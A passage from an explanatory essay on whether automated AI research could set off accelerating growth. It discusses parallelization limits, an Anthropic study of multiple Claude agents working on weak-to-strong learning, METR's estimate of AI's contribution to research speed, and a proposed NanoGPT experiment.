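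Under Trammell's ceiling, the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research, the formula's prediction holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth accelerates later and more gradually. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate once without starting an acceleration. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the present feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

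In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 achieved impressive results on one well-defined problem, how a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher. They shared findings in a forum and submitted ideas to a server that scored them. Their best method recovered 97% of the performance lost by using the weak teacher, compared with 23% for methods that human researchers had developed in a week. When all nine started with the same instructions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress than when each had a different starting point. That comparison measures the value of variety, so we can't use it to work out how much sharing contributed. The best method also gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

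Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research as a whole. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a report in which METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. The report relies on Anthropic's own measure of progress and on data that aren't public. Anthropic says in the Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development. The two statements are compatible because if progress became 1.5 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.4 times as fast, which is less than double. Neither figure separates the effect of many agents from that of better ones.

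The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much more. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI systems suddenly became very good, because both reward enormous persistence in pursuing many accessible ideas. Such work should divide well among agents. Understanding AI notes that teams in the Microsoft and Berkeley experiments helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, which describes much of AI research. But agents can work out a step in a proof using only their own computation, while testing a new training method may take days on thousands of chips.

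Trammell suggests measuring λ directly by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period helps separate the effect of extra agents from the growing difficulty of further improvements. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether the tools make larger groups productive or only give every group a head start.
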